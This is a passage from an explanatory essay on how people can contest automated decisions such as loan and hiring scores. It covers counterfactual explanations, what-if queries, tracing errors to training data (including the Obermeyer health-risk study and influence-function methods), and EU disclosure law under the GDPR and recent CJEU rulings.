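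They also assume that both sides want the correct decision. This holds for an applicant who expects to repay and a lender that wants her business. But an applicant who expects to default may also complain, and a lender may care more about avoiding the cost of reviews than about getting the decision right. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should supply the evidence and who should mediate when the two sides' interests conflict.

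### Discrimination, a poor fit and a wrong figure

Huang and Grote start from the mistakes and ask whether a counterfactual would reveal them. Their main example of discrimination is Kyle Behm, an American engineering student with bipolar disorder. According to a Wall Street Journal report, *Are workplace personality tests fair?*, he applied online for hourly jobs at seven companies in 2012, and all of them turned him down, although he had done similar work before. An employee of the supermarket chain Kroger told him he had scored "red" on its personality test, which suggested he might ignore customers when upset. A version of the test from that year asked applicants how far they agreed with statements such as "You are always cheerful".

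ABA Journal's *Do job personality tests discriminate?* reports that Behm's father, a lawyer, filed charges with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination. The agency added the complaints against Kroger and the pet-supply chain PetSmart to an existing investigation. Huang and Grote instead describe the dispute as a lawsuit.

Behm needed the counterfactual "with a better personality score, you would have got an interview". If that was false, he could hardly blame the test. If it was true, Huang and Grote think it gave him a basis for demanding a review, though he still had to show that his disorder caused the low score and didn't affect his work. He said the disorder had never been an issue in earlier jobs and that his references would have confirmed this. Another applicant could receive the same counterfactual and have no such references.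 So the counterfactual could show Behm that the test mattered, but not that using it was discriminatory. In fact, he learned about the test score from somebody at the store.

Their second case is a model that is accurate overall but doesn't fit one person. A hospital uses the model to predict chronic fatigue, and it puts a vegan named Yaojun at high risk. He learns that he would not be at high risk if he weren't vegan. The pattern is sensible, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause anaemia and fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, and people with this blood disorder tend to have too much iron. The counterfactual shows him which pattern the model applied, and his diagnosis gives him a reason to think the pattern doesn't apply to him.

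Huang and Grote stress how much Yaojun must know to make this connection. Even if he makes it, the model may have reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason, because thalassemia can itself cause anaemia and fatigue. He has good grounds for asking a doctor to look again, but not for having the prediction reversed.

In the mortgage case, Aisha's bank has recorded the wrong ratio of debt to income. If the bank tells her that it would have approved her with a ratio of 40%, she will know something is wrong, because she can calculate from her own statements that hers is 35%. But the bank might instead tell her, just as truthfully, that a larger deposit would have changed the outcome, and she would learn nothing about the error. A counterfactual reveals this kind of mistake only by luck, which is why Huang and Grote would rather have the bank check its figures with her.

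### Which counterfactuals a person needs

Recourse requires features that a person can change, such as savings or work experience. The counterfactuals that help with contesting often involve features that the decision maker shouldn't have used and that people can't easily change, such as race, sex or age. So Huang and Grote conclude that one counterfactual can't be expected to serve both purposes. The night rule is an exception, because our applicant can learn from "you would have been approved at noon" both what to do next time and what to complain about.

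It also follows that the smallest change that would have reversed a decision may not be the one that matters. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a job applicant named Kenji would have got the job either with one more year of experience or if he were white. The software may rate the extra year as the smaller change, but they argue that Kenji should still be able to rely on the counterfactual about race, even if race wasn't the main reason for the rejection. They therefore think it isn't enough to require companies to give the explanation that best conveys why a decision was made.

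Testing each suspicious feature separately can miss discrimination. A woman who isn't white might still have been rejected if she had been white, or if she had been a man of her own race, but not if she had been a white man. Detecting this requires changing race and gender together. With k inadmissible features that each have two possible values, there are 2ᵏ − 1 ways to change one or more of them. That is 3 ways for two features, 1,023 for ten and more than a billion for thirty.

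Huang and Grote regard this growth as a serious drawback, but it may not be one for a short list. A computer can quickly run 1,023 altered applications through a typical loan model, and the lender could report only the ones that change the outcome. Deciding what belongs on the list is harder, since a personality test might be fair to one applicant and unfair to Behm. The method also can't test a feature that the model doesn't receive. A lender that never records race can't test what would happen if an applicant were white, even if its model uses postcodes that closely correlate with race.

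### Evidence that can reverse a decision

An incorrect feature value is the clearest reason to reverse a decision. An applicant's job may have changed, her credit file may list the same debt twice, or a court record may belong to someone else with the same name. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision epistemically contestable if the applicant can prove the true value, the model would have decided differently given that value, and the model itself is right. Under lender A's simple formula, our applicant would get the loan if her true income were $50,000, but not if it were $45,000.

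Assuming that the model is right can favor her. Lender A trained it on old files that also contained errors. If those files often understated income, people with a recorded income of $50,000 earned more than that on average. Entering her true income would then give her the score of a somewhat richer group. The lender has weak grounds to object, since it built the model from those files, but correcting one record still doesn't guarantee an accurate score.

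Overruling evidence concerns facts that the model did not use. If a detector flags a student's work as cheating, the student might produce handwritten notes, early drafts and the document's version history. The detector may have classified the submitted text as well as anyone could, but the teacher should still drop the accusation after seeing this other evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues base this view on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, which holds that people should use all the evidence they have.

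They also offer a supporting theorem, which states that if a lender predicts as well as possible both with and without some extra features, using them never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. This is true for a threshold of 0.50, but it can fail for others. Suppose 81 of 100 similar applicants will repay and the threshold is 0.80. The lender accepts everyone and makes 19 mistakes. New information then divides the applicants into two groups of 50, in which 39 and 42 people will repay. The lender now rejects the first group, because 78% is below the threshold, and accepts the second. It makes 39 mistakes in the first group and 8 in the second, or 47 in total.

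The lender is still better off. It chose a threshold of 0.80 because a default costs it four times as much as a lost customer. Counting each lost customer as one unit, its losses fall from 76 units (19 defaults × 4) to 71 (39 lost customers + 8 defaults × 4). The principle of total evidence still holds as advice about costs, but following it may lead the lender to turn away more people who would have repaid.

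People who submit evidence also choose what to submit. Our applicant will mention her new job contract but may not mention that her partner has just lost a job. Lender A probably has no data on how much a contract like hers improves the odds of repayment. Freiesleben and colleagues note that this reverses the usual roles, because the applicant now has to explain why the evidence matters enough to change the decision, and the result is often a negotiation. They think lenders should be most willing to listen when the model is inaccurate overall or its prediction for the person is uncertain. Some mistakes will remain unavoidable, such as rejecting a person who seems certain to default and then wins the lottery.

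They also count disagreement among equally good models as evidence that can warrant reversal. This seems too strong, because a split like the 13 to 7 one is a good reason for a review but doesn't show that the rejection is wrong. A corrected record or a new fact may then settle the matter.

### Letting people question the model

Much of this evidence is hard to use without access to the model. Our applicant can prove her income with a payslip, but she can't calculate her new score. Three recent proposals would let people submit what-if queries, requests to run the model again on inputs they choose. These queries resemble the interactive modelling that Citron and Pasquale proposed in 2014, but they are meant for challenging a past decision.

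Freiesleben and colleagues make the most modest proposal, which would let a person test a limited set of relevant inputs, mainly to learn whether correcting an error would change the decision.

Huang and Grote would let people query the classifier to look for errors they only suspect. Behm could have tested a better personality score, then a different race, without waiting for the company to pick a counterfactual. This would make it harder for companies to select convenient explanations, and it would let people use what they know about their own lives. But people may not know which parts of their lives are relevant, so Huang and Grote also want case workers who know the law, the statistics and earlier complaints. A case worker who learned about Behm's diagnosis and good work record might have suggested testing the personality score first.

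Stewart (2026) sets out the most detailed version in *Beyond Explanation*, alongside a survey of 168 legal cases, and calls it a right of "counterfactual interrogation". Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, a person could ask for access to a test version of the system and submit up to 50 altered applications. The system would return a score, a confidence interval and a percentile rank for each. The organisation would have to test the same version of the model that made the decision, and if it hadn't kept that version, the presumption would favour the person. Regulators would also specify a standard set of changes that shouldn't matter, such as a differently formatted address.

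If changing an input changes the result enough, the person would have grounds for an appeal, and the organisation would have to justify the difference. Stewart suggests several triggers, including a change that reverses the decision and one that moves the person by more than 15 percentile points. In a worked example, a hiring system gives a 58-year-old engineer named Maria a score of 0.42, below the 0.60 she needs. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. Replacing "J2EE, SOAP" with "Spring Boot, REST" raises it to 0.69.

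The change of graduation year is a strong reason to suspect age discrimination, although someone who graduated in 2011 could hardly have the 25 years of experience that Maria lists. The change of software tools is weaker evidence, because an employer may have good reasons to prefer the newer ones. Stewart accepts that people will dispute which changes ought to be irrelevant and leaves that question to whoever decides the appeal.

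The triggers may also be too easy to meet. Stewart estimates that about 8% of altered applications would move a person by 20 percentile points or more. If the tests were independent, someone who ran all 50 would have a 98% chance of at least one such result, and the proposed trigger is only 15 points. Nearly everyone who kept testing could then appeal. Stewart describes the numbers as a starting point for regulators, who would probably need to adjust them for how many tests a person had run.

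### Privacy, copying, gaming and expertise

All three proposals limit the number of queries, partly to protect privacy, since answers can reveal sensitive information about the people in the training data. Huang and Grote note that methods for preventing such leaks work only if the number of queries is capped, although more queries would give people a better chance of finding an error.

Companies also worry that someone could use the answers to copy the model. Stewart argues that 50 queries cover less than 1% of the possibilities in a system with 10 to 50 features. This is reassuring for a complicated model but not a simple one. Lender A's simple formula has four unknown numbers, a constant and three weights, so our applicant could work them all out from her own score and three well-chosen queries. Similarly, 50 exact scores are enough to copy a linear model with 49 features. Rounding the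 scores would make copying harder. A lender with such a simple model could also show people the formula, if it were willing to give up secrecy.

Stewart responds to the concern about gaming by pointing to fair housing testing in the United States. Since 1968, testers have posed as applicants who differ only in a characteristic such as race, and the practice hasn't led to widespread gaming. This is only partly reassuring, because the testers don't want the flat, while a loan applicant could use what she learns in her next application. Huang and Grote add that privileged people are often better at this kind of manipulation, so access could increase inequality. For fraud detection, Stewart would allow testing only through licensed representatives. Companies might cheat by making the test version behave better than the real one, so Stewart also proposes unannounced inspections.

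The need for expertise may be the hardest limit to remove. Stewart concedes that trained testers carry out most housing tests and that many people would need similar help. Selbst and Barocas worry that, with interactive tools in general, someone who tries a few changes to a complicated model will tend to settle on the simplest rule that fits the answers, and that rule may be wrong. A case worker could help, but none of the three proposals includes a detailed estimate of the cost.

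Our applicant could discover the night rule with one query if she or her case worker thought to ask about the hour. She could then ask the lender to justify the penalty. The lender might not be able to, because neither the query nor the formula shows how the model learned it.

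## Can an error be traced to its cause in training?

Whether lender A's night penalty is a mistake depends on how it got into the model, and very different training histories can produce the same penalty.

### One penalty, three histories

Suppose lender A trained its model on 4,000 old loans, 3,000 from daytime applications and 1,000 from night-time ones, with similar incomes and card debts in both groups. In the lender's files, 61% of the daytime loans and 53% of the night-time loans are labelled "repaid". Least squares turns this gap of eight percentage points into a penalty of 0.08 for night-time applications.

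The training file records defaults by 470 of the 1,000 night borrowers, a rate of 47%, compared with 39% among daytime borrowers. The gap may be real, because the lender's late-night television advertising drew people in financial trouble. Or only 390 night borrowers may have defaulted, and faulty payment software recorded another 80 repaid loans as defaults. In both cases, the learning algorithm receives the same 4,000 rows and produces the same formula. Reading the file or the formula, or running any number of what-if queries, therefore can't show whether the 80 defaults happened.

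A third possibility is that a manager who distrusted night-time applicants added the penalty by hand. The training file might then look quite different, but the finished model would produce the same output for every query.

The right repair depends on how the penalty arose. If the software was faulty, lender A should correct the 80 labels and retrain. The penalty would disappear, and if the rest of the formula stayed the same, the applicant would score 0.54 and get her loan. If the manager made the penalty up, the lender can delete it. If the defaults are real, the lender could replace the hour with a feature for whether the customer came through the advertisement, which wouldn't count against someone who works nights.

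Similarly, a data set may not be enough to determine what caused the outcomes it records. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus point out, in an article included in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, that many causal models can fit the same data. In their example, records of visa applications may look the same whether or not an applicant's religion affected the decision. They recommend adding experiments and expert knowledge.

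### Common causes and their repairs

The table lists the main training-time causes of error, with an invented example of each.

| Cause | Example at lender A | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Software records repaid loans as defaults | Correct the labels and retrain |
| Missing groups | The old loans include hardly any night-shift workers | Collect data on them, or decide their cases another way |
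| A poor stand-in for the quantity of interest | The model predicts late payments, but the lender cares about losses | Choose a better target and retrain |
| Leakage | A feature counts reminder letters, which the lender sends only after a borrower falls behind | Remove the feature and retrain |
| Arbitrary choices | Another random seed would have produced an approval | Compare or combine several models, since none is the true one |

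Leakage means that the training data contain information that will be unavailable when the model makes real decisions. It is easy to miss because it improves test results. Lender A's tests on old loans would show excellent accuracy because it is nearly possible to tell who defaulted from the reminder letters. But new applicants haven't received any letters, so the model would rate almost all of them as safe.

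Medicine has examples of several other causes. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* describes how diagnoses used as labels can reflect a doctor's judgement or a shortage of resources instead of the patient's condition. Features can also be wrong. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, are less accurate for some racial groups.

Some errors arise because groups are missing from the training data. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (2025) cites the Framingham heart-risk score, which worked well for white people of European descent but overestimated average risk when doctors applied it more widely. Errors can also arise when people are included but much of their history is missing. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health* (2026) reports that asthma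 prediction models made more errors for the poorest quarter of children. The review attributes this partly to missing data, as relevant records were missing for 41% of poorer children, compared with 24% of better-off ones.

### How researchers traced one error to its target

In the best-known case of an error traced to training, software was trained to predict a poor stand-in for patients' health needs. American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments, and many use commercial software to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such product at a large academic hospital. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

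The software computed a risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

Obermeyer and colleagues had scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They also had the model's inputs and each patient's later diagnoses, laboratory results and costs, and they knew what the model's makers had trained it to predict. Outsiders rarely get such access. The researchers write that without a model's training data, objective and method, one can only guess why a disparity arises.

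They first compared patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. In a simulation that removed this gap by swapping healthier white patients for sicker Black ones, the share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Obermeyer and colleagues then checked the scores against the next year's medical costs, and most of the gap disappeared. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. The model's makers had trained it to predict costs, and it did so about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They suggest the reasons include barriers to getting care, discrimination and lower trust in the health system. A model that predicts costs accurately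 will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

The researchers could do this without understanding the model's formula, but they needed to know its target and have independent data on health to compare it with. A what-if query about race would have found nothing, because race wasn't an input.

To test whether the target was the cause, they trained three new models in the same way and changed only what the models predicted. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

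| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the model's training target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, while the model's ability to find expensive patients fell by about a quarter. This is much better evidence of a training-time cause than any explanation of the finished model could be, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the result change.

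### What happened after the study

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the company replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This was an experiment, and the paper describes changing the product itself as a goal for a later round of development.

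A news report in the AI Incident Database identifies the manufacturer as Optum. The company confirmed the numbers but called the researchers' conclusion "misleading". It said cost was only one of many factors meant to guide the choice of patients, and that the most important was the doctor's expertise. Obermeyer and colleagues' data give this defence little support. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised it to 26.9%.

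In response, New York regulators told UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company, to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

Milliman (2020), which sells competing risk scores, has since applied the study's test to two of its own models for Medicare patients and found no indication of racial bias by this definition. A vendor's test of its own product isn't independent, but it shows that others can use the method. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports a method that identified the least biased of the three targets from the records of only 1,024 patients, though somebody still has to think of an alternative target before such a method can recommend it.

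*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cautions that the original findings concern one algorithm at one medical centre. The manufacturer's replication on national data largely addresses the concern about using a single centre, but not the concern about studying a single algorithm. In June 2026, Obermeyer was still discussing how much progress the industry had made, in the KFF podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?*

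### Measuring the effect of a single training example

Training data attribution estimates how much individual training examples contributed to an output, whereas feature attribution divides a score among the applicant's own features. The direct way to measure a training example's contribution is to delete one old loan, retrain the model and see how our applicant's score changes. Doing this for 4,000 loans requires 4,000 retrainings, which is feasible for a short formula but not for a large neural network.

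Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. *CUPID* (2025) describes the idea, which is to give one example slightly more weight in training and calculate how the output would respond. In standard notation, the influence of example z on an output f is

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ).

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. The loss ℓ(z, θ) measures how badly the model fits example z, and its gradient ∇ℓ describes how that loss changes as each parameter changes. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss over all the training examples. It measures how sharply the average loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values, so multiplying ∇ℓ by the inverse of H converts one example's gradient into a movement of the parameters. ∇f then converts that movement into a change in the output. The minus sign appears because training moves the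 parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. With n training examples, deleting z changes the output by about −I(z)/n.

Suppose a model is fitted only to lender A's 1,000 night loans and has one parameter, θ, the score it gives every loan. With y equal to 1 for "repaid" and 0 for "default", and a loss of ½(y − θ)², the best θ is the average label, 0.53. For a loan labelled "default", ∇ℓ is θ − y = 0.53. H and ∇f are both 1, so the influence is −0.53. Deleting the loan should therefore raise the score by about 0.53/1,000, or 0.00053. The exact increase, 530/999 − 0.53, also rounds to 0.00053.

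The estimate gets worse for larger deletions. Adding up the influences of the 80 false defaults predicts that deleting them would raise the score by 0.042. The true rise is 0.046, from 0.53 to 530/920, or about 0.576. If lender A instead corrects the 80 loans by relabeling them as repaid, the score rises by 0.08, to 0.61.

In this simple model, all 470 recorded defaults also have the same influence, whether they happened or not. An investigator can use attribution to find the loans behind a penalty, but someone has to check the payment records to find out which labels are false.

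Mislabelled examples are easier to find when their features don't match their labels. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) searches for mislabelled images of handwritten digits by their self-influence, the effect an example has on the model's fit to that same example. A 7 labelled "1" stands out because it looks like the other 7s, but a repaid loan labelled "default" may be harder to find because it may look just like a loan that did default.

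*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that many methods score a group of training examples by adding up the members' individual scores, which can count near-duplicates more than once.

### How accurate are the estimates, and what do they cost?

Influence functions work well for models such as logistic regression, where training has a single best solution and the calculation is simple. They are harder to apply to neural networks, for which researchers have had to approximate the formula. Neural network training is also partly random, so even a perfect method could predict only how a retrained model would behave on average.

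In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) avoid the randomness by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data. They can then ask how one specific model would have turned out with different examples. This suits a dispute over a decision better than an average does, because one particular model rejected our applicant. Their method, also called MAGIC, treats training as a long chain of small updates and works backwards through it, adding up each example's effect on the output at every step.

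To test MAGIC, the researchers deleted random sets of training examples, retrained the model, and measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. With 1% of the data deleted, MAGIC reached 0.96 for an image classifier, against 0.25 for existing methods. For a language model with two billion parameters, it reached 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC became less accurate as the deletions grew towards 20% of the data, for the same reason that the estimate for 80 loans was worse than the estimate for one.

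Each output needs its own calculation, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. A lender with 1,000 complaints would therefore need as much compute as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs. The older methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, are slower for a single output, but the compute they need barely rises with the number of outputs. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) gives a lower estimate for the backward calculation, comparable to training, and notes that one calculation yields predictions for every possible set of deletions.

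Whether an error can be traced also depends on the training procedure. Ilyas and Engstrom's method works only if small changes in an example's weight have smoothly varying effects, and many standard procedures don't meet this condition. One workaround is to start the analysis after a few hundred training steps, but this rules out attributing anything to the data used before that point. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) likewise found that the validity of its scores depended on the training recipe, and defines each score only for a stated stretch of training.

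Tests of the methods that need less computation give conflicting results. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25, a search method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, beats gradient-based attribution on some benchmarks and loses on others. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) checks its estimates against 100 models, each retrained on a random half of the data. Random deletions are convenient to test, but faulty payment software would affect a set of similar loans, and a method that handles random deletions well might do worse on those.

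All these methods need far more access than a query does:

| Method | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|
| What-if query | The running model |
| Retraining without an example | Training data, code and settings, plus the seed and data order to reproduce a particular model |
| Influence function for a simple model | Training data and the final parameters |
| TRAK | Training data and several checkpoints (copies of the model saved during or after training) |
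| MAGIC | Training data in its original order, code, and saved states of the training process |

The last row doesn't require storing a copy of the model from every step. The algorithm behind MAGIC can start from the nearest checkpoint and rerun the missing steps, as *GUILD* (2026) explains.

Even perfect attribution would miss some of the causes in the earlier table. In Obermeyer and colleagues' case, every training label was a cost, so the error did not come from any particular subset of patients, and deleting any of them would have left the target unchanged. People missing from the data have no influence scores.

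### Who is accountable when several organisations hold the records?

Lender A may not have the material these methods need. A credit bureau could have supplied the payment histories and a software company could have trained the model, leaving the lender with only the scores. In that case, the bureau can check whether the 80 defaults happened and the software company can explain why the model uses the hour, but of the three, only the lender knows that it turned our applicant away.

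Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliamentary committee, which can question it and pass judgement. Accountability requires information, an explanation, and the possibility of consequences. Busuioc assigns responsibility both to the companies that provide AI systems and to the public bodies that buy and use them. An investigation therefore has to cover how the system reached its output and what people then did with it.

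The health-risk case shows why both are necessary. The manufacturer chose cost as the target, which was reasonable for predicting spending, but hospitals used the scores to find patients who needed care. Neither the target nor the use looks wrong by itself, so the error becomes visible only when somebody compares them. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that data scientists, compliance staff and clinicians may each have lacked the knowledge to notice it.

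If each organisation is accountable only for its own part, all of them can truthfully say that they did that part correctly. It seems better for the decision maker, which chose to rely on the score, to answer to the person affected and to require its suppliers by contract to keep records and hand them over in a dispute. The suppliers should still answer for their own mistakes. The New York regulators took a similar approach when they told UnitedHealth to defend the product or stop using it, though UnitedHealth also owned the manufacturer.

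### Is inscrutability a failure of record-keeping?

In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that no computer system is wholly inscrutable. People build a system for a purpose and decide it is good enough to use, and others can examine those decisions even if they can't follow every calculation. When a system's makers say they can't understand it, Kroll thinks they have usually chosen not to do the necessary design, testing and documentation. He considers it malpractice to use inadequate technology anyway.

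Kroll would therefore ask how the developers chose their requirements, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. He also wants systems to be reproducible, so that running the same process again gives the same result. Computers are deterministic, and even a process that uses random numbers can be repeated if its developers save the seed.

The health-risk study supports much of this. The researchers found the cause by knowing the target and measuring outcomes, without an account of each score. For the causes in the earlier table, the most useful records would be:

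- the target, what the score is for, and which other targets the developers considered
- who or what produced each label, and by what rule
- which people the data leave out, and why
- when each feature's value became known, which would expose leakage
- the code, seeds, data order, checkpoints and any changes made by hand

Such records could also show which of the three histories led to the night penalty. Original payment logs would show that the 80 defaults were false, a list of manual changes would include the manager's, and marketing records would show which borrowers had come through the advertisement.

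But records contain what people knew, so even a thorough record can repeat a shared mistake. Obermeyer and colleagues report that a Society of Actuaries evaluation of ten widely used algorithms measured their accuracy by how well they predicted costs. In a careful design file from that period, a developer might have explained, with references, why cost was the right choice. No developer's files contained the reasons Black patients cost less, since those lay in the patients' dealings with the health system. Some patterns also arise from thousands of examples together, not from a decision that anyone could have written down. Kroll accepts that designers can't foresee everything and wants them to keep measuring a system's results after release.

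Kroll's argument is more convincing as a standard for developers than as a description of what investigators will find. He says information about design decisions is always available, but he also says poorly documented systems with serious effects on people are remarkably common. Calling lender A's missing files malpractice assigns blame, but our applicant still doesn't know where the penalty came from. Kroll also doesn't say how much care is enough, and he notes that a mistake alone doesn't prove malpractice.

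### Correcting a model changes other people's decisions

Once lender A knows the cause, it can correct the labels or choose a new target and then retrain the model, or it can edit the finished model directly. It could edit its short formula by setting the night penalty to zero. Our applicant would then score 0.54, and daytime applicants' scores would stay the same. That is the right result if the 80 defaults were false. If they were real, the model would overestimate night applicants' chances of repaying by an average of eight percentage points. Kroll warns that raising a group's scores in this way can lead to more defaults and leave the group worse off.

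The lender could instead retrain the model without the hour of application. The new model would fit the average repayment rate across all 4,000 loans, which is 59%, so daytime scores would fall by 0.02 and night scores would rise by 0.06. Our applicant would score 0.52 and get her loan. But a man who applied at noon and never complained would drop from 0.51 to 0.49 and lose his loan, even though nothing about him had changed.

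Editing is harder in a neural network because the penalty isn't stored in a single number. The same parameters contribute to many patterns, so a change meant for night-time applications may also affect those made at noon. The lender would have to test the edited model on a wide range of cases to check for such side effects.

When places are limited, correcting a model almost always means that some people lose theirs. In Obermeyer and colleagues' experiment, the programme took the top 3% of patients whichever target the model predicted, so changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions moved a net 13 or so of every 100 places from white to Black patients. The patients who lost places generally had higher predicted costs but fewer predicted illnesses. That justifies the change if the programme exists to help the sick, but less clearly if it exists to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues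 say its purpose was partly to reduce costs, which may be why the index they developed with the manufacturer combined predictions of cost and illness.

Changing the features may also help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) examines the choice of risk factors in the same health-risk case. If, say, people who live far from a hospital spend less on care than equally sick people nearby, a cost model that uses distance will lower their scores. Dropping distance could then make the scores predict illness better, even though they would predict cost less accurately.

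Retraining can also change decisions unrelated to the error, since a new seed alone can reverse some people's results. Lender A can limit this by keeping the old seed and data order, so that any differences come from the correction. It should then rerun the applications it rejected under the old model. Our applicant could ask for a rerun only if someone tells her that lender A has found a fault.

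## What must decision makers disclose by law?

Lender A may discover that its software mislabelled 80 loans and not disclose it. Whether the applicant learns of the night rule depends largely on what the law requires the lender to tell her. As of December 2026, those requirements vary with where she lives, what she applied for, and whether a human took part in the decision.

### The GDPR and the missing word "explanation"

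The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 to most organisations that handle personal data in the EU. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

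Article 15(1)(h) also gives someone subject to such a decision the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the decision's significance and expected consequences.

Neither article mentions an explanation. The word appears in recital 71, part of the preamble, which has no binding force of its own, and legal scholars disagreed for years about its legal significance. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of an individual decision. In their view, lawmakers considered including one in the binding text but left it out, and Article 15 requires only a general description of how a system works, which an organisation could write before deciding about anyone. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that year that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights. Shortly before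 the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc judged that opinion had shifted towards reading a right to explanation into the GDPR.

### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 has a loophole. A credit agency can say that it only calculates scores, and the lender that makes the decision can say that it doesn't know how the agency calculated them.

After a lender refused a loan to a person known as OQ, the German credit agency SCHUFA told OQ the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the features and their weights as a trade secret. It argued that the companies buying its scores made the decisions.

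The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, rejected this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The court wanted to close the loophole that would exist if the score counted only as preparation. OQ then couldn't get the information from SCHUFA, which would have made no decision, or from the lender, which wouldn't have it.

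The judgment doesn't specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score. In OQ's case, the German court had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. A score that a lender weighs against many other factors might not count.

Lender A both scores and decides, so if its model rejects our applicant automatically, Article 22 covers her. If a loan officer reads her file and decides for himself, it probably doesn't. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers consumer loans but not job applications. It gives borrowers a right to a clear explanation and a review whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if a human also took part.

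### What counts as meaningful information

In the next case, a mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that showed very good credit standing, which is hard to reconcile with the refusal.

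An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that CK was entitled to a better explanation. The company supplied nothing more, and Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to do so. CK sued again, and the second court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what the company disclosed.

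In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU settled the main dispute about Article 15(1)(h) by holding that it gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. But the court did not adopt the expert's list. Handing over a complex formula or describing every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The person must be able to understand which of her data the system used, however complex the system is. For profiling like CK's, the court suggested that it could be sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which amounts to one or more counterfactual explanations.

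The words "actually applied" seem to exclude Hadfield's solution, in which a bank may offer any legitimate reason that fits the data. If the hour at which our applicant applied lowered her score, lender A can't comply by inventing an account based on income alone. The duty to show which data the system used also limits what a lender can hide by choosing among true counterfactuals. Lender A might tell her only that an income of $50,000 would have changed the outcome, but it would still have to let her see that the model used the hour of her application.

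The court also considered CK's two conflicting results. If the company calculated the good score one way and the assessment behind the refusal another way, it has to explain the difference. This is close to what Pasquale wants, but it applies only within one company, so a lender doesn't have to explain why another lender disagrees with it.

The Austrian court had asked whether CK should receive information on the origin of the model's parameters, but the CJEU didn't address this in its answer. The right concerns how a system used the person's own data. Our applicant could therefore learn that she lost 0.08 because of the hour without learning that the penalty came from 80 false defaults in other people's files.

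### Trade secrets as a defence

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret excused it from telling CK any more. Austrian law supported this argument by generally denying people access to their data if access would compromise a business or trade secret.

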